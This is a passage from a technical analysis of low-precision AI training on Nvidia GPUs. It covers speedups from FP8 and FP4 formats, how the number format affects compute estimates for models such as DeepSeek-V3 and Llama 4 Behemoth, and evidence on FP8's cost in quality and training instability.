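These ratios depend on how much circuitry Nvidia gives each format, so the number of bits doesn't determine them. A format can lose speed from one generation to the next. For 8-bit integers (INT8), the speed Nvidia quotes with sparsity for an HGX server fell from 72 quadrillion operations per second with B200s to 3 quadrillion with B300s. A B300's INT8 speed is a twenty-fourth of its speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

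### Gains between generations

The gain from the H100 to a later chip depends on which formats the analyst compares.

| Formats compared | H100 to GB200 | H100 to GB300 | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 with BF16 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| FP8 with FP8 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 8.8× |
| Fastest with fastest (FP8 with FP4) | 5.1× | 7.6× | 17.7× |
| BF16 with FP4 | 10.1× | 15.2× | 35.4× |

Comparing chips' BF16 speeds shows what a developer gains by replacing its chips and keeping its training method. The gain from H100 to GB200 comes mostly from a bigger GPU. According to Nvidia's post on Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, a Blackwell GPU has two pieces of silicon and 208 billion transistors, while the H100 has one piece and 80 billion transistors. Each GPU in the GB200 therefore has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, and 2.5 times its BF16 speed.

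Anyone who compares chips by their fastest formats should name the formats. In its post, Nvidia gives the GB300's NVFP4 speed as 7.5 times the H100's speed. The H100 has no FP4 hardware, so this figure compares FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the H100.

Dividing the GB300's FP4 speed by the H100's BF16 speed is the most misleading choice. The resulting 15-fold gain comes from changing both the chips and the format, but this comparison attributes all of it to the new chips. A developer could have doubled the peak speed of its H100s by switching them to FP8. Training a real model also can't achieve the full 15-fold gain, since parts of the training never run in FP4.

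Most figures for Rubin are so far projections rather than measurements. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs that GB200 racks would need. Rubin's peak FP4 speed is only 3.5 times the GB200's, so if both systems train in FP4, a fourfold gain would also require improvements elsewhere, such as in memory or networking.

### Measured speed on an 8-billion-parameter model

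Nvidia compared BF16 with three low-precision methods on B200 GPUs. Its experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3 8B and an internal model of similar design. It reported these speeds in trillions of FLOP/s per GPU:

| Method | Micro-batch | Layers kept in BF16 | Speed | Gain over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | all | 1,165 | – |
| FP8, one scale per matrix | 2 | first and last | 1,547 | 1.33× |
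| MXFP8 | 2 | none listed | 1,540 | 1.32× |
| NVFP4 | 4 | last four | 1,850 | 1.59× |

Each training step used 128 texts of 8,192 tokens. BF16 training reached 52% of the B200's BF16 peak, FP8 training 34% of its FP8 peak, and NVFP4 training 21% of its FP4 peak.

Nvidia doubled the micro-batch (the number of texts that a GPU processes at once) for NVFP4, which takes up less memory. A larger micro-batch usually raises speed in any format because the chip does more arithmetic each time it loads the weights. Some of the 1.59× speedup in the NVFP4 row therefore comes from the saved memory rather than faster multiplication, though a developer with the same GPUs still benefits from it.

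The main reason the gains fall so far short of two and four is that a narrower format speeds up only part of the work. Let f be the share of the BF16 run's time that goes into the multiplications the developer moves to the new format, and let s be how many times faster those multiplications become. If the BF16 run takes 1 unit of time, the new run takes 1 − f for the unchanged part and f/s for the rest. The total gain G is therefore

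G = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Solving for f gives

f = (1 − 1/G) / (1 − 1/s)

For FP8, G is 1547/1165 = 1.328 and s is 2, so f = 0.247/0.5 = 0.49. For NVFP4, G is 1.588 and s is 4, so f = 0.370/0.75 = 0.49. Both results imply that the switch sped up work that took about half of the original running time.

If f stays at 0.49, even infinitely fast matrix multiplication could not quite double the training speed, because the other 51% of the time would remain. The GB300's FP4 ratio of six would raise the gain only from 1.59 to 1.70. Each move to a narrower format also brings a smaller gain than the last. Once the multiplications run in FP8, they take up only a third of the shortened training time, so doubling their speed again makes training 20% faster.

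### Where the other half of the time goes

Some of the slow half is arithmetic that developers keep in 16 bits or more. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 7 billion weights in the linear parts of those layers. By the rule of six, these weights require 42 billion FLOP per token. With texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 6 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 32, or about 6.4 billion, and the output head adds about 3 billion. The linear layers account for 81% of the total. The share done in low precision falls to 76% if the first and last layers stay in BF16, as in Nvidia's FP8 method, and to 71% if the last four do, as in its NVFP4 method.

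If every operation took the same time in BF16, those shares would give gains of 1.6 in FP8 and 2.1 in NVFP4. The measured gains were 1.33 and 1.59, so the exempted arithmetic explains only part of the shortfall. The rest comes from work that takes time despite involving few operations, such as normalizing activations, updating the weights and exchanging data between GPUs. Much of this work depends on how fast the chip reads and writes its memory, and that speed is the same whatever format the multiplications use.

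Low precision also adds work, because every block must be scaled and rounded, which takes time. Nvidia's NVFP4 method adds a random Hadamard transform, which multiplies both inputs of Wgrad by a 16 × 16 matrix to spread outliers over their neighbours. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the transform adds less than 1% to the operations of Wgrad, but the chip may need to move the inputs through memory again.

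If o is the overhead as a share of the BF16 run's time, the total gain becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s + o). Nvidia's results would then also fit an f of 0.7, with an overhead of 10% in FP8 and 15% in FP4. The 0.49 is therefore best understood as net of overhead, and the exact agreement between the two formats is probably partly luck, given the different micro-batches and exempted layers.

Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* provides a measurement from outside Nvidia, though Lambda rents out Nvidia's chips and so has an interest in the result. Lambda trained Llama 3.1 8B to a target quality on eight B200s and reports an average speedup of 13% from FP4 over FP8 across ten trials. But its table lists 86.22 minutes for FP8 and 99.21 for FP4, which would make FP4 slower. Lambda probably swapped the column headings, in which case FP4 took 13% less time and was 1.15 times as fast. Nvidia's speed for NVFP4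 is 1.20 times its speed for FP8. Lambda's gain could be smaller because FP4 needed slightly more training to reach the target, which a test of speed alone would miss.

### Larger models and the MLPerf results

The share f should be higher in larger models. Doubling a layer's width quadruples the operations per token in its matrix multiplications but only doubles the number of activations to normalize, round and scale. The exempted arithmetic also becomes a smaller share of the total. With 8,192-token sequences, Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, does about 95% of its operations in the linear layers, compared with 81% for the 8B model.

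Other features of large runs push f down. Attention takes a larger share when the texts are long, and it depends partly on how fast a chip can compute exponentials. That speed rose only 11% between the H100 and the GB200, from 4.5 to 5 trillion per second, before Nvidia doubled it in the GB300. Larger models also need more GPUs, which spend time exchanging data. Mixture-of-experts models also spend time sending tokens between GPUs, and they split the arithmetic into smaller matrices.

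MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, offers some evidence about the balance between these effects. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, so its times include any extra training that a low-precision run needs. Nvidia compared its results for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GPUs in two 2025 rounds, versions 5.0 and 5.1. With the H100's speed set to 1, the GB200 reached 2.2 in version 5.0 and 3.2 in version 5.1, and the GB300 reached 4.2 in version 5.1.

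| Step | Measured gain | Gain in quoted dense peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200, version 5.0 | 2.2× | 2.5× (same format) |
| GB200, version 5.0 to 5.1 | 1.45× | 2× (FP8 to FP4) |
| GB200 to GB300, version 5.1 | 1.31× | 1.5× (FP4) |
| All three steps | 4.2× | 7.6× |

The new chips came closer to their quoted gain than FP4 did to its own. The 1.45-fold gain on the same model of GPU is the best estimate of FP4's contribution to the 4.2-fold improvement, but it is probably too high because Nvidia improved its software between the rounds. The gain from GB200 to GB300 isn't purely an effect of FP4 either. Lambda reports that its GB300 system, using FP8, beat a GB200 system by 27% in the official results. The two chips have the same quoted FP8 speed, so if the GB200 entry also used FP8, the gain must have come from something else, such as memory, attention speed or software.

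Nvidia's *3 Ways* post makes the format's effect look larger. It reports that 512 GB300s completed the benchmark in 64.6 minutes in NVFP4, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier FP8 submission. The scores of 4.2 and 2.2 have the same ratio, so the 1.9 figure appears to include the change from GB200 to GB300 as well as the change of format.

Results from larger clusters give a similar figure for the format and software together. Nvidia set a record of 10 minutes on the same benchmark with 5,120 Blackwell GPUs, 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell result in the previous round, which therefore took about 27 minutes. A run on 2,560 GPUs took 18.79 minutes, 1.44 times as fast as the previous best. Nvidia attributes that gain to NVFP4 and general software improvements. Doubling the number of GPUs made the run another 1.88 times as fast. These runs are far too short to show whether FP4 keeps its advantage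 over months of training. The 64.6-minute result, for example, used only about 550 GPU-hours.

Training in FP4 was 1.45 times as fast as in FP8 on the 405-billion-parameter model and 1.15 to 1.20 times as fast on the 8-billion-parameter models, as expected from the argument about model size. If the whole 1.45 came from the format, the multiplications moved to FP4 would account for 77% of the running time in BF16, compared with 49% in Nvidia's smaller test. Switching such a model from BF16 to FP4 would then make training about 2.4 times as fast on a GB200, whose quoted FP4 speed is four times its BF16 speed, and about 2.8 times as fast on a GB300, whose quoted ratio is six.

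## Estimating the operations in a run trained at low precision

Analysts can estimate a run's raw operation count from the model and its data, or from the chips and how long they ran. Only the chip-based estimate depends on the number format. Getting the format wrong can double that estimate for an FP8 run and cause a larger error for an FP4 run.

### Two routes to a raw count

An analyst can estimate the operations from the model by multiplying the active parameters by the training tokens and by six, then adding the operations for attention if the training sequences are long. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published enough detail, because an estimate from hardware usually requires guessing the utilization.

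The formula for the hardware route is

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

1. Multiply the number of chips by the running time. Many developers publish the product directly, in GPU-hours.
2. Look up the chip's dense peak speed in the format of the run.
3. Multiply by the utilization, measured against that same peak.

The condition in the third step matters because utilization is the speed a run achieved divided by a peak. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second reaches 40% of its BF16 peak, or 20% of its FP8 peak. Multiplying either percentage by the matching peak gives 400 trillion. The estimate is wrong if the percentage comes from one format and the peak from another.

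That mistake is easy to make because the available utilization figures mostly come from 16-bit runs. In its older guide to these methods, Epoch AI supports its suggested values with runs by Google, OpenAI and Nvidia that predate large-scale FP8 training. It also advises assuming that a big company trained a big model in the format with the best performance, which at the time meant FP16 or BF16. Following this advice literally for a GB300 would now mean assuming FP4. At 40% of the FP4 peak, each GPU would perform 6,000 trillion operations per second. That is 2.4 times its BF16 peak and far above any speed in Nvidia's published tests of FP4 training on the closely related B200.

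### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to try both routes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and pretraining took 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. The rule of six gives

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to US export rules by cutting its 64-bit speed and the bandwidth between GPUs. It has the same BF16 peak as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s, so its FP8 peak should be 1,979 trillion. The 2.664 million GPU-hours equal 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. In that time, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the BF16 peak or 1.9 × 10²⁵ at the FP8 peak. DeepSeek therefore achieved 35% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak, if its operations are counted by the rule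 of six.

An outsider who knew the GPU-hours and the format, but not the size of the model, might apply a typical utilization of 40% to the FP8 peak. The result would be 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2.3 times too high. Soon after the model came out, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *artemium's shortform* made a similar estimate, multiplying 2.8 million H800-hours by an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed 40% utilization. The product is 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 times the count from parameters and tokens. The commenter's figure for the peak was too low, which made the error smaller.

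DeepSeek later reported a utilization of 38.94% in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), specifying that this was relative to the BF16 peak, although most of the arithmetic was in FP8. The paper also puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The rule of six gives 222 billion because it omits attention.

| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
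|---|---|---|
| Rule of six | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's cost per token | 250 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, DeepSeek's utilization with the BF16 peak | 9.59 × 10⁹ s × 989 trillion × 38.94% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 40% of the BF16 peak | 9.59 × 10⁹ s × 989 trillion × 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 40% of the FP8 peak | 9.59 × 10⁹ s × 1,979 trillion × 40% | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

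The second and third rows agree almost exactly, which confirms that 38.94% belongs with the BF16 peak. They are weaker confirmation of each other, because DeepSeek probably calculated the total GPU-hours from the training speed instead of reading it off a log. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. If so, the total may leave out time lost to interruptions.

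A smaller ambiguity concerns attention. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the full attention matrix is unnecessary. Some engineers count only the necessary half, and others count the whole matrix. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP/s per GPU with half the matrix and 432 trillion with all of it, which raises the utilization to 43.73%. Each GPU processed about 1,540 tokens per second, so each half of the matrix accounts for about 30 billion FLOP per token. Subtracting the necessary half from the 250 billion leaves 220 billion, close to the rule of six.

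This also suggests that neither figure includes the extra module that DeepSeek trained alongside the model to predict one token further ahead. The module has one layer, compared with 61 in the main model, and requires another pass through the output head, so it probably adds a few percent to the operation count. Using the GPU-hours for the whole project instead of pretraining alone would add another 5%, mostly for a later stage that taught the model to handle longer texts. Both effects are much smaller than the factor of two that depends on the number format.

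### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives a speed instead of a utilization percentage. Meta was training Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model at the time, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. A speed per GPU replaces both the peak and the utilization in the formula, so the analyst needs only the number of chips and the training time.

Meta published the model's active parameter count (288 billion) and the size of its training mixture (more than 30 trillion tokens), but not the training time. The rule of six gives 6 × 2.88 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed Meta reported, the cluster performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would finish the run in 48 days.

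Suppose instead that an outsider knew of the 48 days but not the speed. Meta didn't name the GPU in its description of the run, but if it was the H100, assuming 40% of the FP8 peak would give 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is twice the count from parameters and tokens, and just above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Assuming 40% of the BF16 peak would give 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as the count from parameters and tokens.

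These figures describe the run Meta planned. The 30 trillion tokens are for the Llama 4 mixture as a whole, and Behemoth was still training when Meta published the figures. According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on the model family, Meta later abandoned Behemoth without releasing it, so the actual run may have used fewer operations than planned.

### Choosing a utilization for an FP8 run

In both examples, the BF16 peak gave a better estimate than the FP8 peak, even though the developers trained in FP8. This isn't a general rule. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives a speed of about 585 trillion FLOP/s per H100 and calls it 60% "BF16-equivalent" utilization. Because the report names the format, readers know which peak to use.

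| FP8 run | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (if on H100s) | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| ZGCM-1 | 585 | 59% | 30% |

For ZGCM-1, an estimate that assumes 40% of the BF16 peak would be about two-thirds of the true operation count, and one that assumes 40% of the FP8 peak would be about 1.35 times the true count.

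An analyst can do better by converting the utilization along with the peak. If a narrower format makes training G times as fast, and its peak is s times the BF16 peak, then

utilization in the narrower format = BF16 utilization × G/s

*ZGCM-1* attributes a speedup of about 1.5 to FP8 and the accompanying system changes. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on RTX 5090 graphics cards, measured a speedup of 1.36 at 1.7 billion parameters. If s is 2, these speedups would turn a BF16 utilization of 40% into 27–30% of the FP8 peak.

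That range fits ZGCM-1, but it would still overstate the operations for DeepSeek-V3 and Behemoth by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Both are large mixture-of-experts models, whose GPUs spend much of their time exchanging tokens. DeepSeek found that communication between servers would take about as long as computation, so it scheduled the two to run at once. GPUs still sat idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step while waiting for other stages of the model, and DeepSeek reserved some of each GPU's processing units for moving data. For a model of this kind, 40% of the BF16 peak happens to work because the gain from FP8 and the loss from communication roughly cancel.

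No run could reach 100% of the FP8 peak, since some of its arithmetic stays in 16 bits. In Puro-2B, FP8 covers 72% of the computation. If FP8 runs twice as fast as BF16, the shortest possible time is 0.72/2 + 0.28 = 0.64 of the time for an all-BF16 run at peak speed. The ceiling is 1/0.64 = 1.56 times the BF16 peak, or 78% of the FP8 peak. An analyst who knows the share of each format can divide the achieved throughput by this mixed ceiling to see how well the developer used the hardware. An analyst who only wants to count operations can use any peak, as long as the utilization was calculated from the same one.

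### Evidence for a run's format

The best evidence of the precision used in training is a statement in the technical report, followed by the settings in the training code. The format of the released weights is much less reliable. Puro-2B's developers converted weights to FP8 just before each multiplication but saved their checkpoints in BF16, so anyone who inspected only those files would conclude that they had trained in BF16. Developers also often convert finished models to narrower formats than they used in training. Meta, for example, advertised that Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Behemoth, fits on a single H100 when its weights are 4-bit integers.

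The chip used in a training run rules out some formats, such as FP4 on an H100. But Blackwell chips support BF16, FP8 and FP4, so knowing the chip is not enough to identify the format used on newer clusters.

A run's speed is also weak evidence of the number format it used. DeepSeek's 385 trillion FLOP/s would be unremarkable for a BF16 run on the same GPUs. Even ZGCM-1's 59% of the BF16 peak doesn't prove that its developers used FP8. Epoch AI's guide cites 62% utilization for GSPMD, a Google system, from before FP8 training was common. Only a speed near or above the BF16 peak would be strong evidence of a narrower format.

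A developer can also change formats partway through a run. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tested a switch from NVFP4 to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens and continued to 20.6 trillion. It found no gain on downstream tasks and kept its NVFP4 method for all of the final model's pretraining. If Nvidia had adopted the switch, an outsider estimating operations from GPU-hours would have needed a separate peak throughput and utilization for the training after the switch.

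### How common FP8 training is

Epoch AI's May 2025 survey, the widest evidence on training formats, identified the format for 272 of 837 notable models. Its software searched technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision" and extracted the surrounding text. GPT-4.1 then judged which format the developer had used in the original training. When a report and the code disagreed, the report took precedence, since developers often update their code afterwards. Epoch AI checked the results against 194 entries it had labelled by hand and found eight errors, most where the format had to be inferred from context.

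An error rate of 4% matters much less than the 565 models whose format is unknown. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on a larger set of more than 1,500 models, identified the format for 570 of them and saw similar trends. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on which models Epoch AI considers notable. The larger set doesn't remove the bias from missing data, because both sets lack formats for models whose developers keep their methods secret.

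Epoch AI forecasts that FP8 will become standard around 2028, assuming that it spreads about as quickly as FP16 and BF16, which each became the default within five years. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that BF16 was near the end of this adoption cycle and FP8 was at the start. It expected 4-bit training to follow, if developers could keep it stable.

Some developers have moved faster than that schedule. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, also from 2025, Nvidia compared its 12-billion-parameter FP4 model with an FP8 model rather than a BF16 one, so it already regarded FP8 as an adequate baseline for training on 10 trillion tokens. In 2026, Nvidia disclosed NVFP4 pretraining for both Nemotron 3 Super and the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. *ZGCM-1* and *Puro-2B* show that FP8 has reached small models and, in Puro-2B's case, a very small budget. But these are only a handful of reports, and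 developers who get a new format to work have a reason to publish. Nvidia also sells the chips that make low precision attractive. The reports are good evidence that FP8 and FP4 are practical for open models, but weak evidence of what share of developers use them.

Epoch AI's forecast could be right even if FP8 is spreading rapidly at the frontier, because the survey counts models and the largest models take most of the compute. Suppose 10% of new models used FP8 and each took 20 times as much compute as the average model in BF16. FP8 runs would then account for 2/(2 + 0.9), or 69%, of all training operations. These figures are invented, but Epoch AI found that early adopters tend to be near the top of the compute range. For someone tracking the largest runs, the date when half of all models use FP8 may come years too late to be useful.

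### Closed frontier models

The developers of the largest closed models usually publish neither the inputs for the rule of six nor the training format. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The blog post *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* points out that OpenAI's launch video mentions aggressive use of low-precision training. This makes plain BF16 less likely, but "low precision" could mean FP8 in most layers or only some, and an outsider would need to know which before choosing a utilization.

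If an outsider knows the chips and the time, the remaining error depends on how they handle the number format. The table starts from a BF16 run at 40% of peak. For FP8 it uses the speedup of 1.5 from *ZGCM-1*, and for FP4 the factor of 2.8 that Nvidia's benchmark results suggest for a large model on GB300s. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s per GPU.

| Assumption | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% of peak | 396 | 1,000 |
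| FP8 with a speedup of 1.5 | 594 | 1,500 |
| FP4 with a speedup of 2.8 | not supported | 2,800 |
| 40% of the peak in the fastest format | 792 | 6,000 |

On H100s, the first two rows differ by a factor of 1.5, so an outsider who assumed a middle speed of about 485 trillion operations per second would be off by a factor of at most 1.2 because of the format. On GB300s, the plausible speeds run from 1,000 to 2,800 trillion, and a middle value of about 1,700 trillion would be off by a factor of at most 1.7. The usual spread in BF16 utilization, from 30% to 50%, adds a factor of about 1.3. If both errors went the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2.2, which is within the threefold range that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" estimates. But an outsider who assumed 40% of the FP4 peak for a run that was really in BF16 would get an estimate six times too high.

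For most closed models, the chips and training time are also uncertain, which can affect the estimate more than the number format does. Epoch AI rates its estimate for GPT-4 as "Speculative", with a range of a factor of 31 in either direction, because it relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

When even that information is missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute it knows, then finds how much compute corresponds to the new model's scores. This method doesn't depend on peak speeds, but its estimate can differ from the raw count of operations. If training in FP4 made a model slightly worse, its scores would correspond to a smaller BF16 run, and the estimate would fall below the raw count. A better training method would raise the estimate, so Epoch AI tries to use reference models of similar efficiency.

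Wrong assumptions about the number format also tend to bias estimates in the same direction. If closed developers have moved to FP8 and FP4 while outsiders still assume BF16 speeds, hardware-based compute estimates for those developers will tend to be too low, and averaging over more models will not correct the error.

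## What FP8 pretraining costs in quality

When developers train the same model on the same data in FP8 and in BF16, the FP8 model usually ends with a slightly higher loss. In the comparisons that report a figure, the gap is about 0.25% or less. Some FP8 runs have failed outright, mostly because of how the software scaled the numbers or which parts of the model it rounded.

### Matched runs in FP8 and BF16

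Before using its FP8 method to train DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek compared it with BF16 on two smaller mixture-of-experts models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, one had 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 230 billion and was trained on about 0.9 trillion. The relative difference in loss between the FP8 and BF16 versions stayed below 0.25%. However, the larger model was trained on a sixteenth as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek has not published a BF16 version of DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

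Nvidia trained a smaller model for much longer, using 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) report that the model's validation perplexity in MXFP8 stayed within 0.5% of the BF16 model's. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 0.5% difference in perplexity is a difference of about 0.005 in loss. For a model with a loss of 2, that is 0.25%, the same limit as DeepSeek's. The team simulated MXFP8 on Hopper chips (the H100's generation), so the experiment didn't test the sums inside real 8-bit hardware.

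Other reports give no figure for the gap. *Puro-2B* describes the quality of its FP8 training as comparable to that of BF16. In *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025), a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens had nearly indistinguishable loss curves in the two formats. *MOSS* (2025) reports closely aligned curves for a 7-billion-parameter model that trained 34% faster in FP8. But a gap of 0.005 would be invisible on a chart where the loss falls from 10 to 2, so these results don't rule out a gap as large as the limits from DeepSeek and Nvidia.

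*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia paper about training algorithms, has the largest comparison from 2026 but doesn't give a figure either. It reports a "small loss gap" between MXFP8 and BF16 for two mixture-of-experts models trained on 1 trillion tokens each. On the smaller model, MXFP8 lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.3 to 67.8 but raised the average coding score from 56.6 to 58.8. With MXFP8, the larger model scored higher on MMLU and had higher averages in coding, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. These gains probably come from benchmark scores varying by a point or two between runs, not from rounding. That variation would make the benchmarks too noisy to detect a loss gap of 0.2%.

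The table lists the comparisons on models with at least 8 billion parameters, all against BF16.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | 8-bit method | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | FP8, one scale per 128 activations | below 0.25% |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 230 billion | about 0.9 trillion | same | below 0.25% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 8 billion | 15 trillion | MXFP8, simulated | below about 0.25% |
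| Khona and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | MXFP8 | "small" |
| Khona and colleagues | 72 billion (8 billion active) | 1 trillion | MXFP8 | "small" |
| *FP8-Flow-MoE* | 16 billion | 200 billion | FP8 | no figure |

### Is the gap larger than the noise?

Two runs of the same model in the same format end with slightly different losses if they start from different random weights or process the data in a different order. DeepSeek calls its gap "well within the acceptable range of training randomness", but it didn't publish repeated runs that would show how wide that range is.

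Qiao (2026) did repeat the runs in *CurveFP*, a paper proposing a rival 8-bit format, though on a tiny model. He trained a 128-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with three random seeds in each format, then tested the FP8-trained models once with FP8 arithmetic and once with BF16.

| Training | Testing | Perplexity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 22.490 ± 0.020 |
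| FP8 | FP8 | 22.616 ± 0.013 |
| FP8 | BF16 | 22.541 ± 0.018 |

With FP8 in both training and testing, perplexity rose by 0.127, about six times the standard deviation among the BF16 runs. Loss rose by 0.0056, or 0.18%. About 60% of the perplexity gap disappeared when Qiao ran the same weights in BF16, so most of it came from rounding during the test and not from worse weights. A model trained in BF16 would also have some of that rounding error if its developer later converted it to 8 bits for users. The remaining gap of 0.051 is about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that FP8 training itself worsens the weights, though three runs per format is a small sample.

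FP8 probably reduces model quality slightly, but the difference could easily go undetected in a single pair of runs. Nobody appears to have repeated FP8 and BF16 runs with several seeds at the scale of DeepSeek's tests, so the comparison of that difference with random variation between runs relies on one small model.

### Outliers and scale factors

FP8 training goes wrong most easily when a matrix contains a few very large values. Suppose the largest entry is 1,000 and the software uses one scale for the whole matrix. To fit 1,000 into E4M3, it multiplies everything by 0.448. An entry of 0.002 becomes 0.0009, which is less than half of the smallest positive E4M3 value (about 0.00195), so it rounds to zero. If the entry instead shares a scale only with neighbours no larger than 1, the software multiplies it by 448, and the result, 0.896, rounds to 0.875. Scaling back gives 0.00195, an error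 of about 2%.

DeepSeek confines outliers in this way by giving each run of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. This complicates the software, because activations must be grouped along one dimension of the matrix for the forward pass and along the other for the backward pass. To avoid regrouping, DeepSeek's engineers tried 128 × 128 blocks for the gradients of the activations as well. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning that its loss rose and did not recover. The engineers suspect that some tokens have much larger gradients than others, so that a few tokens determine the scale for all 128 in a block.

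Smaller groups also make better use of the eight bits. A group of nearby values needs less range than a whole matrix, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients, where earlier methods had used E5M2. Nvidia made the same choice for MXFP8. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the two layouts were about equally good for gradients in an 843-million-parameter model, but E5M2 made an 8-billion-parameter model substantially worse, which a test of only the smaller model would have missed.

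Scaling FP8 values doesn't prevent errors when their products are added. DeepSeek found that H800s keep only about 14 bits in these sums. In a test on random matrices with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved partial sums into FP32. Zhao and colleagues credit both this change and the finer scaling for keeping the loss gap below 0.25%.

### Values that all round the same way

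A scale can also be too small. The rule in the MX standard can leave the largest scaled value in a block above 448, the E4M3 maximum, so the hardware clamps it. This does the most damage when the values in a block are close together. If they all lie between 0.93 and 0.97, the rule sets the scale to 1/512, and the scaled values run from about 476 to 497. The hardware clamps all 32 values to 448, which becomes 0.875 when scaled back. The differences between the values are lost, and each is 6–10% too low.

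Nvidia's rule rounds the scale up, which would make it 1/256. A weight of 0.93 would become 0.9375 and a weight of 0.97 would become 1. These errors are smaller and can generally go in either direction, so they tend to cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products. Clamping errors accumulate because clamping always shrinks a number.

Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, identified this kind of clamping as a main cause of failure. They trained nearly 1,000 language models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters in BF16 and in simulated 8-bit and 6-bit MX formats. The BF16 runs were stable. Some runs failed in every MX combination they tried, especially those of larger models trained for longer. The gradients usually grew gradually before the loss suddenly jumped.

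To find the cause, they trained a much simpler network to imitate a fixed one, with the same starting weights and data in each format. At a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.0005, two networks were unstable in FP32 and six in FP8. They traced many of the failures to layer normalization, which multiplies activations by learned weights that tend to cluster near 1. When the software rounded these weights to 8 bits, it could clamp whole blocks of them to a single value. About 1% of activations had the same problem. The resulting gradients were wrong in a consistent direction, and the error built up until training failed.

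The language models trained stably when MX formats were used only in the forward pass, or when activations were kept in BF16 while the weights stayed in MX formats. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, models matched the BF16 baseline at the sizes tested. But both remedies give up much of FP8's speed, because the first leaves two of the three multiplications in a wider format and the second gives every multiplication a 16-bit input.

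The timing of a precision change also mattered. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, an account of the work on the institute's website, Anand and Su (2025) describe a small network that reliably failed around step 5,100. Switching it to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it.

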